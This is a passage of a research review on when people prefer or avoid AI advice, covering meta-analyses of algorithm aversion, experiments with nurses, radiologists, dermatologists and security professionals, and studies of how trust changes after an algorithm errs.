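| High | Low | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| High | High | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| Low | High | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| Low | Low | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

If results follow a bell curve, about one in five new studies of a task in the top row would still find a preference for humans. For tasks in the bottom two rows, about one in six would find a preference for AI. The second row looks the most reliable, but it is based on only 14 samples of participants. The table also shows that people were no more averse to AI when it seemed both less capable and too impersonal than when it seemed only one of these.

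Qin and colleagues also tested something close to the objective-subjective rule. Thirteen coders rated how much each task involved logical reasoning and how much it involved emotions. Neither rating predicted when people would prefer AI, whether the researchers combined the two or paired one of them with capability or personal treatment. Medical diagnosis, for example, requires a lot of reasoning, but patients may still want someone who will listen to their particular symptoms.

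One weakness of the framework is that coders, not the original studies' participants, rated capability and personal treatment. If coders think AI is better than humans at a task, most participants probably did too, so their preference for AI isn't very surprising. The framework also doesn't say how to identify a task that requires personal treatment. Predicting who will attract Julia sounds like one, but a forecaster who classed it that way would have expected aversion, and Logg and colleagues found appreciation.

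### How two averages fit together

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) also combines two decades of experiments, with 440 effects and 76,142 participants, and reports an average aversion of d = −0.21. This nearly agrees with the analysis by Qin and colleagues, despite their positive result. Averaging the four rows of the table above, weighted by number of effects, gives about −0.23. The average is negative because researchers have studied more tasks for which people prefer humans.

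The average is a poor forecast for any particular task. In their full results, Zehnle and colleagues report a 95% prediction interval of −1.20 to 0.78. If results follow a bell curve, about a third of new studies would find a preference for AI. They found slightly more aversion for subjective tasks (−0.26) than for objective ones (−0.19), but the difference could easily be chance.

Whether the human was an expert made a clearer difference. The average effect was −0.27, indicating aversion to AI, when studies compared AI with a human expert, and 0.01 when they compared it with a non-expert. About four-fifths of the effects involved an expert, so the overall average mostly describes how people feel about replacing experts with AI. Most of the effects also concerned AI with extensive autonomy, where the average was −0.28, compared with −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy. The second figure is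 probably a better guide to how people respond to a chatbot whose advice they are free to ignore.

Performance mattered here, as it did in the medical experiments. Aversion was −0.53 when the AI was worse than the human, −0.23 when they were equally good and −0.11 when the AI was better. Aversion also varied by domain, from −0.12 in operations and management to −0.80 in transportation, though the transportation figure comes from only seven effects. It was −0.19 in healthcare and −0.45 in law and public safety. Aversion was somewhat stronger when the stakes were higher (−0.28 compared with −0.17), but this difference could also be due to chance.

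Both meta-analyses found that a study's design affects its result. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, aversion was −0.38 when the same participants judged both the AI and the human, and −0.19 when separate groups judged one each. Qin and colleagues likewise found more appreciation with separate groups. Seeing both options may draw attention to what the machine lacks. A website that offers "chat with our assistant" next to "speak to a nurse" resembles the first design, while using a chatbot alone on a phone is closer to the second.

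Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion was by far the strongest for robots (−0.83), although from only 13 effects. This conflict needn't worry anyone making predictions about chatbots. Qin and colleagues also found more appreciation in countries with low unemployment, and more aversion in countries with high education and internet use. These are comparisons between countries, so they don't show that educated individuals or frequent internet users are more averse.

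### The trend over time

Aversion is weaker in more recent studies. Zehnle and colleagues found average effects of −0.33 before 2010, −0.47 in 2010–2014, −0.42 in 2015–2019 and −0.12 from 2020 on. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), which combined 287 effects from 136 studies, also describes a small and decreasing reluctance to accept AI. But all three meta-analyses draw on much the same literature, so they don't independently confirm one another.

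Nearly all of the decline in the figures came after 2019. Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from Valenzuela's business school, instead describes a steady decline, especially since ChatGPT and similar tools appeared in 2022. The figures can't show much about ChatGPT's effect, because the newest studies in the analysis are from 2023, and studies usually take a year or more to run and publish. Researchers may also have changed the tasks, machines and human advisers they studied, which could lower the average without anyone changing their mind. To separate these explanations, someone would have to repeat an old experiment with the same materials and new participants.

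### What people say and what they do

The decline looks different for judgments of AI than for choices about using it. In studies from 2020 on, Zehnle and colleagues found no aversion when people judged how competent or useful AI was (0.02), but some in their feelings (−0.17) and behavior (−0.19). Qin and colleagues also found more appreciation in attitudes than in behavior.

But only 67 of the 440 effects came from studies that measured actual behavior. Those effects averaged −0.14, compared with −0.23 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. According to the published abstract, aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, but the separate comparisons support this only weakly. Aversion was slightly weaker in studies with real incentives and slightly stronger in field studies, and neither difference was statistically clear.

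Ratings can help a forecaster rank questions by how willing people are to ask a machine, since people who would hate to have a computer assess their parole probably differ from people who want help with a spreadsheet. But ratings can't show how far someone will move toward the advice, and in the wilderness experiment by Amiot and colleagues they did not reveal the difference in behavior. Ratings also leave out convenience. A survey participant can prefer a doctor without having to wait for one, while a patient with a rash at two in the morning may have only the chatbot.

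### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

A recent experiment shows how the choice of measure can affect the result for health advice. In July 2025, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg had 1,502 American adults read conversations in which a fictional patient asked for advice (*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, 2026). The adviser was a licensed nurse answering through an online portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The conversations were about eating eggs with high cholesterol, going to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and freezing one's eggs to preserve fertility. On each topic, the advice was the same whichever adviser gave it.

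In the cholesterol and chest conversations, participants rated the human nurse's advice 3.53 for credibility on a five-point scale, the AI nurse's 3.13 and ChatGPT's 3.21. When asked whether the patient should take the advice, from 1 (definitely no) to 4 (definitely yes), they gave average answers of 3.36 for the human nurse, 3.20 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT. So the human nurse led the AI nurse by 10% of the length of the scale on credibility, but by only about 5% on whether to follow the advice. The gap in ratings of the advisers' competence was about 13%. Someone who saw only the competence ratings would expect the label to affect patients' decisions much more than the answers about following the advice suggest. Even those answers were about a fictional patient, and participants didn't have to act on them.

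The AI nurse did no better than ChatGPT on any of these measures, despite its medical-specialist label. The human nurse's advantage wasn't significantly larger for chest discomfort than for cholesterol, though we might expect it to be if people wanted a human when the stakes are high.

The content of the advice mattered at least as much as its source. Some participants read advice that matched common sense, such as going to the emergency room immediately. Others read advice that was accurate but surprising, such as treating the chest discomfort as acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. Participants were more willing to recommend the commonsense advice (3.40 versus 3.12), a larger gap than the one between the human nurse and either AI. The difference between commonsense and surprising advice was about the same for all three advisers.

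On average, participants preferred the human nurse. But people who were more skeptical of medicine, for instance because they believed they understood their health better than most doctors, tended to rate the AI nurse's competence higher. The correlation was only 0.18, and ratings of ChatGPT didn't show the same pattern. Landrum and colleagues had planned this analysis as exploratory, so the result is a reason to check skeptical patients separately rather than an established effect.

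The researchers removed anyone who couldn't correctly identify the adviser. This ensured that the remaining participants had noticed the label, but it probably makes labels look more important than they are for patients who skim a message in a busy portal.

### Classing a new question

These findings suggest a way to make a first estimate for a new question. The health department with the shingles chatbot could use it as follows.

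1. Write down the exact question, who would otherwise answer it, and whether people are asking for themselves. "How common is shingles after 65?" and "Should I get the vaccine while I'm having chemotherapy?" are on the same topic, but people are much more likely to want a personal answer to the question about chemotherapy.
2. Ask some of the intended users whether they think the chatbot or the human would answer better, and whether the answer has to take their own circumstances into account.
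3. If they think the chatbot would do better and don't need a personal answer, start from d = 0.27 in favor of the machine. Otherwise start from 0.4 to 0.5 in favor of the human.
4. Use the prediction interval for the range. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, a d of 0.27 is about 7 points, but a new study could plausibly find anything from 4 points in favor of the human to 17 in favor of the machine.
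5. Look for an experiment with the same kind of human adviser and the same outcome, and give it more weight than the average. If the alternative is a nurse, the experiment by Landrum and colleagues is a better starting point than one about strangers guessing weights.

Zehnle and colleagues compared stakes, autonomy, domain and expertise one at a time, so the effects they found may overlap. If studies of high-stakes decisions also tend to use expert advisers, adjusting the estimate further for both stakes and expertise would count part of the same effect twice.

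These numbers compare a machine's advice with a human's, and don't measure the effect of the chatbot's advice compared with no advice. A d of −0.4 therefore doesn't mean the chatbot will put people off the vaccine. In the nurse experiment, participants preferred the human but still thought, on average, that the patient should take ChatGPT's advice. A department deciding between a chatbot and no service needs an experiment with a group that gets no advice.

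The forecaster should record the classification before seeing any outcomes, because it is easy to explain away an unexpected result by deciding that people must have wanted personal treatment after all. The wording of the chatbot's introduction should also be final before anyone asks the users, because it may move a question from one class to another, as the dating ads did.

The age of the evidence is a larger problem. The newest studies that Qin and colleagues included are from 2022, and about 90% of the effects in Zehnle and colleagues' analysis came from studies that presented the AI only in text. Many participants were judging a short description of a system they had never used. A current chatbot can ask about a patient's medications and adjust its answer, so users may no longer see it as impersonal, and the older studies may overstate their aversion. But we cannot assume the aversion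 has gone, since Americans in July 2025 still found the same advice less credible from ChatGPT than from a nurse.

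## How much the person already knows

A nurse can check a chatbot's advice about chest pain against years of training, while most patients can't. But knowledge of the subject is only one kind of expertise. Others are skill with numbers and experience with AI, and a person may have a lot of one kind and little of the others. A cardiologist, for example, may never have used a chatbot. So we can't assume that experts will resist machines and everyone else will follow them.

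### Skill with numbers

In the weight-guessing experiment by Logg and colleagues, numeracy correlated with reliance on the algorithm at 0.21. Among people told the advice came from humans, the correlation was −0.12, which could easily be chance. So the numerate participants weren't just more open to advice of any kind. But a correlation of 0.21 means numeracy scores account for only about 4% of the variation in how far people moved toward the advice, which makes them a poor guide to what any one person will do.

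### Experience with AI

Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) studied experience with AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an airplane belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then saw a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could switch their answer. The researchers measured knowledge of AI with two quiz questions, familiarity by what people had read or heard about it, and experience by whether they had programmed or used applications they recognized as AI. The table shows participants' estimated chance of switching after seeing the AI's recommendation.

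| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a middling background in AI switched most, as Horowitz and Kahn had predicted. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge. However, they examined this pattern only in answers that followed AI advice, so the results don't show whether the same people would also have switched more for a human. Few people were at the top of the knowledge scale, since only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly. The survey also dates from 2022, before chatbots were widely used, and a middling background today probably includes much more direct experience with AI.

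People who were better at the task relied a little less on both AI and human advisers. Participants had first identified five airplanes for practice and learned how well they did. Each extra correct answer lowered the chance of switching by 1.1 percentage points when the adviser was an AI and by 0.8 points when it was a human.

### National security professionals

Logg and colleagues studied knowledge of the subject in their fourth experiment, with 70 national security professionals, most of them U.S. government employees or contractors, and 301 online workers. Everyone guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and made three forecasts:

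- whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016
- whether a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of that year
- whether the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017

They then saw advice (163 pounds for the weight, and 20%, 12% and 54% for the forecasts) and answered again. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm, and the other half read that the weight came from another person and the forecasts were averages from people in a forecasting tournament.

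The online workers gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to the human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the 0.30 typical for human advice. (Logg and colleagues show the weights for each group and label only in charts.) The difference between professionals and online workers was d = 0.60, about twice the overall difference between the two labels (d = 0.29).

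The professionals didn't favor human advice over the machine's, so calling this algorithm aversion would be misleading. Unlike the online workers, they gave the algorithm's advice no extra weight. If an agency's analysts ignored a forecasting model, this result suggests that they would also ignore a panel of human forecasters brought in to replace it. Logg and colleagues cite a similar finding from law, where experienced attorneys gave less weight than law students to a second opinion on a likely verdict.

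The professionals' forecasts were also less accurate than the online workers' when both groups received the algorithm's advice. With human advice, the two groups were about equally accurate. Logg and colleagues, who measured error with the Brier score, attribute the difference to the professionals' refusal to use the algorithm's advice.

This result rests on only three forecasts. The sanctions came two days before the deadline, which gave the 12% advice a very poor score of 1.55. If they had come in January, the same advice would have scored 0.03. Someone who copied the advice on all three events would have averaged 0.68, worse than always answering 50%. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence for any estimate of how much accuracy professionals lose over a career by moving less than it is for the claim that they moved less.

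The groups differed in other ways too. The professionals were older, 67 of the 70 were men, and they could win an iPad instead of $10. Their average rating of how often they made forecasts at work was only 3.7 on a seven-point scale, so some of them may not have been expert forecasters.

### What radiologists said and what they did

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor saw eight X-rays with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the doctors read that it came from an AI model and half that it came from an experienced radiologist. The instructions described both sources as performing on par with experts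 in the field.

The radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it carried the AI label. The other physicians rated it about 0.2 points lower, a gap that could be due to chance. The difference between the two gaps could also be due to chance, so we can't conclude that only experts are averse to AI advice.

The label made no clear difference to the accuracy of either group's final diagnoses. Accuracy alone could hide a difference in deference, because a doctor who trusts the AI less should do worse when it is right and better when it is wrong, and the two effects could cancel out. Gaube and colleagues also checked for that pattern and found no clear sign of it. The radiologists followed the software more than one would have expected from their opinions of it.

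Expertise did help doctors catch mistakes. Radiologists were less likely than other physicians to accept the wrong diagnosis every time they saw one (about 28% compared with 42%) and more likely to reject it every time (28% compared with 17%). The study's design may have encouraged doctors to accept bad advice, because they saw it before giving their own diagnosis, whereas the national security professionals had to commit to an answer first.

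### Doctors advised by language models

Newer experiments that give doctors advice from language models can show how much the doctors follow it. These experiments usually have no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show whether doctors would follow a colleague more.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, saw a model's answer with its sources, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted the model's answer in 64% of the cases where they were wrong and the model was right, and gave up their own correct answer in 35% of the cases where the model was wrong.

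Doctors followed the model more often when they thought at least one source supported its answer. With apparent support, they adopted 77% of the correct answers they needed, compared with 34% without it. But they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases where the model's wrong answer seemed to have support, and in only 2 of 25 where it didn't. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign these judgments at random, so doctors who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to think its sources supported it.

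The form of the advice mattered in another experiment. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases, with or without advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than those without help. They gave the same diagnosis as the model more than 90% of the time when it was right and 30% when it was wrong. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses agreed with a wrong first choice between 63% and 80% of the time. The model was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, so a few confusing cases could change these figures a lot. Some doctors would also have reached the same diagnosis unaided.

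Specialists also benefited from the step-by-step reasoning, gaining 13 points on cases within their own specialty. In contrast, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists. A lack of improvement doesn't prove that specialists resisted the suggestions, though, since a specialist who already knows the answer can't improve by agreeing with the model.

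There is also evidence that doctors leave good advice unused. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. But the doctors had to decide what to ask the model, so either poor questions or distrust could explain the result.

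The older pattern therefore holds only in part. Experienced doctors seem better at resisting wrong advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which laypeople followed incorrect AI advice more readily than experienced physicians did. But doctors advised by language models have not shown the blanket discounting that Logg and colleagues saw, and they may not notice how much they follow the models. A German trainee quoted in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* uses such models for ideas but says, "I don't let myself be persuaded."

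### Why experts might move less

Experts may be right to rely on themselves, because the more accurate people are on their own, the less weight they should give to the same advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, offer some support for this. They gave the airplane task to 236 U.S. Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 young people with university experience from the earlier survey. The cadets identified 77% of the practice airplanes correctly, while the survey respondents got 52%, barely better than guessing. When the AI was wrong on the easier airplanes, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the survey respondents about 18%. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, and they treated AI and human advisers about the same.

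Still, neither practice scores nor background in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice once the researchers accounted for which group people belonged to. Military training or the three years between the surveys may explain why the groups differed. Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice equally often, but their counts appear to include people who had agreed with the AI from the start, so they are of little use for measuring stubbornness.

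Overconfidence is a better explanation when experts ignore an adviser who knows more than they do. The national security professionals were no more accurate than the online workers, so their expertise probably didn't justify ignoring the advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, review earlier work and conclude that experts defer less mainly because they are confident in their own competence. But overconfidence can't explain why Chanda's dermatologists dropped a correct answer for the model's wrong one a third of the time.

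If experts discount machine advice because they see the machine as a threat to their professional standing, they should discount it more than a colleague's advice. The professionals and attorneys discounted human advice too, which counts against this explanation. In the X-ray experiment, doctors still rated AI advice lower after Gaube and colleagues controlled for how strongly they identified with their profession and valued their autonomy. That doesn't rule out the threat explanation, because the researchers didn't report whether the doctors with the strongest professional identity showed the largest gap in ratings.

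Psychologists and psychotherapists provide the most suggestive evidence that experts discount machine advice. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, they preferred AI-written psychological advice overall when they didn't know who had written it. Yet 94% preferred whichever advice they believed an expert had written. This could be professional pride, but the participants were guessing who wrote the advice, and may have assumed that a person wrote the advice they liked better.

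Wolczynski and colleagues' own experiment points to a more mundane cause, the effort of checking advice. Participants made personal finance decisions and never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less advice as the series went on, although all of it was sound. When the AI stayed silent on some randomly chosen decisions, this decline was smaller and they accepted more of the advice they did get. People who felt less knowledgeable tended to accept less. Experts who seem to distrust a machine may be tired of evaluating its advice so often.

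### Before predicting that experts will resist

If the health department also wants its nurses to use the shingles chatbot, it should have some of them answer typical patient questions without help and compare their accuracy with the chatbot's before predicting resistance. If the nurses are more accurate, they should often overrule the chatbot. If the chatbot is more accurate, the department should find out whether the nurses would follow a human specialist on the same questions, because nurses who ignore both need a different remedy from nurses who ignore only the machine. It also matters whether the nurses answer before seeing the advice and whether they have time to check its sources.

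The department shouldn't rely on job titles or ratings of the software. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people with more investment expertise reported more moral trust in an AI adviser than people with less expertise did, but they moved less toward its advice. The radiologists followed the advice more than their ratings suggested.

An experiment that changes only the label can also make well-informed experts look prejudiced, or hide a real preference. Suppose laypeople move 45% of the way toward an algorithm's advice and 30% toward a person's, while experts, who know more, move a third as far in each case, 15% and 10%. The experts' gap is only 5 points, compared with 15 for laypeople, and a small experiment would probably miss it, even though both groups give the algorithm one and a half times as much weight as the person.

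Experts may also know things about the supposed adviser that laypeople don't. A radiologist who has worked with software that raised many false alarms has a reason to doubt that CHEST-AI performs as well as a specialist, even if the instructions describe it that way. Experts may also disbelieve the label on written advice, because they may be able to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, physicians correctly identified 78% of the answers written by clinicians and 72% of those written by the model.

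When human and machine advice differ in content, experts may be responding to the quality of the advice. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which laypeople found ChatGPT's answers to questions about sleep more helpful than those of sleep specialists, while professionals found the opposite. The professionals may have been loyal to their colleagues, or they may have noticed weaknesses that the laypeople missed. To find out, researchers would need to check the answers for errors and show each one both as ChatGPT's and as a specialist's. For numerical advice, they should compare how far each group moves toward the advice with how far it ought to move given its own accuracy, instead of using laypeople as the standard for experts.

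## What happens after people see the machine make a mistake

In the experiments that gave algorithm aversion its name, Dietvorst and colleagues had some people watch a statistical model make forecasts, some of which were wrong. These people were less likely to bet on the model than people who hadn't watched it, although it was more accurate than the human alternative in all five experiments.

### Betting on the model

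In Studies 1, 2 and 4, participants played a business school admissions officer. They read eight facts about a real former student, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality, and predicted how the student had ranked against classmates on a mix of grades, reputation and career success. In Studies 3a and 3b, they predicted where a U.S. state ranked in number of airline passengers, the task that Logg and colleagues later borrowed. For each task, the researchers built a model that used the same facts the participants saw.

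Before the bet, some people saw the model's forecasts next to the correct answers, some made their own forecasts and saw how they had done, some did both, and a control group did neither. This practice round covered 15 students or 10 states. In Study 2, everyone did both.

Finally, participants chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. In the business school task they usually earned $1 for each of ten forecasts that came within 5 percentiles of the truth, and they had to pick one forecaster for all ten. In the airline task they could earn up to $1 on a single forecast. In Study 4, participants chose between the model's forecasts and those of a person who had taken part in Study 1.

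Study 3b was the largest, with 1,036 online workers. This table uses counts from *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the original data.

| What participants saw before choosing | People | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 267 | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 261 | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

Overall, 57% of the people who hadn't seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 43% of those who had, a difference of 14.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 21). Seeing their own errors didn't have a comparable effect on people's willingness to bet on themselves.

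Most people who hadn't seen the model perform preferred it to their own judgment, so the experiment is not evidence of a general aversion to algorithms. It fits well with the results of Logg and colleagues, whose participants usually hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake.

The drop varied a lot between studies. In Study 1, the published test statistics imply a gap of about 40 points between people who saw both forecasters and people who hadn't seen the model. In Study 4, the gap was a little over 20 points by the same calculation. Study 4 is the better guide to how people choose between a machine and a human adviser, because the alternative to the model was another person.

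### A better forecaster that looked bad

The human forecasters made 15% to 29% more error than the model in the business school task, and 90% to 97% more in the airline task. Of the 741 people who saw both perform, 83% saw the model do better in the practice round. Even those people were less likely to bet on the model than people who hadn't seen it perform, though in Study 3a this difference could have been due to chance.

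In the business school task, however, the model was only slightly more accurate than guessing the 50th percentile every time. In Study 1's practice round, the model was off by about 23 percentiles on average, compared with about 25 for that constant guess and about 27 for participants. In the forecasts that counted, the model came within 5 percentiles only about 18% of the time, and participants 14%.

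People in the control group expected the model to come that close 47% of the time and themselves to do so 37% of the time. Both estimates were much too high. People who had seen both forecasters estimated 37% for the model and 32% for themselves. Their beliefs about the model were more accurate than the control group's, but they made worse bets. They had lowered their estimate of the model by about 10 points and their estimate of themselves by only about 5.

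### Why the model loses more

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in a model faster than in a human who makes the same mistakes. In all four studies that varied what people saw, seeing the model perform lowered their confidence in it. Confidence in the human showed a clear drop after people saw the human perform only in Study 4. The loss of confidence in the model statistically accounted for part of the drop in bets on the model.

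Lower confidence in the model didn't fully explain why people avoided it after seeing it make mistakes. In Study 3b, people who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own rated their confidence in the model at 3.4 on a five-point scale and their confidence in themselves at 2.9, yet 58% of them bet on themselves. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. A survey in which users say they trust a machine about as much as their own judgment may therefore overstate how many will use it.

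People may also rely less on a machine after it makes a mistake because they believe machines can't learn from their mistakes. Participants rated humans as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and the model as better at weighing information consistently. But they gave these ratings after the bet, and none of the five studies tried to change the belief, so the studies can't show that it caused the drop in reliance. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) lists this belief as one possible reason for lower reliance after errors, along with inflated expectations of accuracy.

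*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) proposes another cause. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, it found that people have diminishing sensitivity to error. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12.

People can prefer a worse forecaster if each additional unit of error disappoints them less than the one before. Suppose disappointment grows with the square root of the error. A model that is always off by 4 causes a disappointment of 2 every time. A person who is right half the time and off by 10 the other half has a larger average error, 5, but causes an average disappointment of about 1.6. Someone trying to minimize average disappointment would choose the person.

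According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, Dietvorst and Bharti had people choose between their own predictions and an algorithm's in tasks that varied in predictability. The algorithm always used the best possible strategy. People were more likely to choose their own predictions when the task was less predictable, even if they recognized that the algorithm was better on average. If this holds elsewhere, people will resist a good model more when it picks stocks than when it predicts something regular, because even the best stock forecasts are often far off.

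The hope of a perfect forecast can't explain the whole drop in the 2015 experiments. In Study 3b, participants in every group thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state's rank exactly right. Among the individuals who thought so, 63% of those who hadn't seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had, a drop of 8 points instead of 14.5.

*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* disputes the idea that people hold machines to a harsher standard. Its participants learned the size of an AI's or a human forecaster's previous error. They didn't abandon the AI when the two had made the same error, but they did when its error was larger than they would have expected from a human. This could explain why people in the 2015 experiments who saw only the model's forecasts rejected it, since they may have compared its actual errors with an optimistic guess about their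 own. It doesn't as easily explain why people who saw both sets of forecasts also rejected the model. Perhaps they saw the forecasts one at a time and never worked out the averages, in which case telling them both average errors might have prevented some of the bad bets.

### Attempts to repeat the finding

According to *Replication report resources*, a set of course notes, Jung and Seiter repeated Study 3b in 2021 and found an effect of similar size, and theirs is the study's only published replication. The finding therefore looks solid for that task, but evidence from other tasks is more mixed.

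*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) reports an experiment in which people could follow a financial adviser over a series of days. Adoption started at 56% for a human adviser and 58% for an algorithm. By the seventh day the algorithm was ahead by about 16 points. Then the advice failed, and adoption fell to 56% for the human and 54% for the algorithm. Adoption of the algorithm fell much further, as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict, but it ended about level with the human because it had risen more beforehand. By the tenth day the algorithm was ahead again, 65% to 58%, though that lead could be due to chance.

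*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023) followed 87 people through a series of forecasts and did not find algorithm aversion immediately after bad advice. A sample that small could easily miss an effect the size of the one in Study 3b, so the result is only weak evidence against that finding.

Longer experience may even make people more willing to rely on an algorithm. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) had people predict over 40 rounds whether a share price would rise or fall, with the option of using an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. People who relied on intuition usually did significantly worse. Someone who gets feedback on 40 forecasts has many chances to discover this, whereas someone who sees 10 or 15 may notice the algorithm's errors without learning how much worse intuition is.

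### Letting people adjust the forecast

Participants in the 2015 experiments had to either accept the model's forecasts unchanged or not use them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested whether people would be more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. The numbers here come from a draft by Dietvorst and colleagues that describes four experiments.

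In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how high school students had scored on a math test. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use it when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts. In the second experiment, about airline passengers, letting people adjust or overrule the model raised the share who chose it from 47% to between 75% and 77%.

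The third experiment tested how much freedom people needed to adjust the model's forecasts. Of those who couldn't change the forecasts, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% of those limited to 5, and 68% of those limited to 2. Moving a forecast by 2 percentiles does little to correct it when it is typically off by 17.5, so people seem to have wanted some say in the result more than the power to fix it. Those who could move forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by only 5 on average.

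In these three experiments, people chose before using the model. The fourth tested what happened afterward. In it, 818 people made ten forecasts and then learned how far off they had been. Only those who had to use the model's exact forecasts became significantly less satisfied with the process and less confident in it. When everyone chose a method for ten more forecasts, 30% of the people who had been free to adjust the model chose to rely on it entirely, compared with 12% of those who had not.

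Other researchers have replicated the main effect in *Comparing Different Kinds of Influence on an Algorithm in Its Forecasting Process* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2022) and in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), which reports a preregistered experiment with 280 people. The effect is large compared with those of most attempts to reduce algorithm aversion. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 effects from 32 experiments on a wide range of remedies and found a small average effect of 0.23.

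Chatbot users already have this freedom, since they can take part of an answer and ignore the rest. One group in the first experiment could similarly use the model's forecasts as much or as little as they liked, and they saw every one. Their forecasts were about 8 percentiles from the model's, compared with 19 for people who forecast without seeing it. So people who knew the model was often wrong still stayed fairly close to it when they didn't have to accept or reject it outright. The drop in Study 3b, where the choice was all or nothing, may therefore overstate how much an error would reduce a chatbot's influence.

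### When a chatbot has given bad advice

Someone who uses a forecasting model eventually learns what happened and can see how far off the forecast was. Many chatbot answers can never be checked this way. A person who asks a chatbot whether to confront their sister about money, and then does, will see what happens but not what would have happened if they had kept quiet.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, studied this kind of advice using dilemmas that set self-interest against consideration for others. In one, a person has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

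In the first study, 189 people in the UK read advice written by GPT-4o, labeled as coming from either ChatGPT or a man with a PhD in philosophy. Altruistic and selfish advice led to answers about 13 points apart under one label and 15 points apart under the other. People rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the label had no clear effect on their answers. A study this size could have missed a difference of around 10 points between the labels.

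The second study gave people a reason to doubt the machine. Its 490 participants answered a dilemma, then tried a chatbot called AdviceAI that the researchers had instructed to be either useful or useless. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the useful version at 38 and the useless version at −33.

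Everyone then returned to the original dilemma and saw sensible advice attributed to AdviceAI, which didn't depend on the version they had used. The selfish advice moved people about 18 points toward the selfish option in both groups. The altruistic advice moved people 6 points if AdviceAI had been useful and 11 if it had been useless, a difference that could be due to chance. The results are consistent with a bad record slightly weakening the advice's effect, by perhaps 5 points out of 24, but not with it eliminating the effect.

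The 2015 experiments measured something different, which may be why their result looks like the opposite of this one. Their participants had to choose a forecaster before seeing the forecasts they were betting on, so they could judge it only by its record. People who used AdviceAI saw the advice and could judge it directly, although they said they were less willing to follow it if AdviceAI had been useless earlier. A bad experience may therefore stop people from opening a chatbot but do little to protect them from its next plausible answer if they open it anyway.

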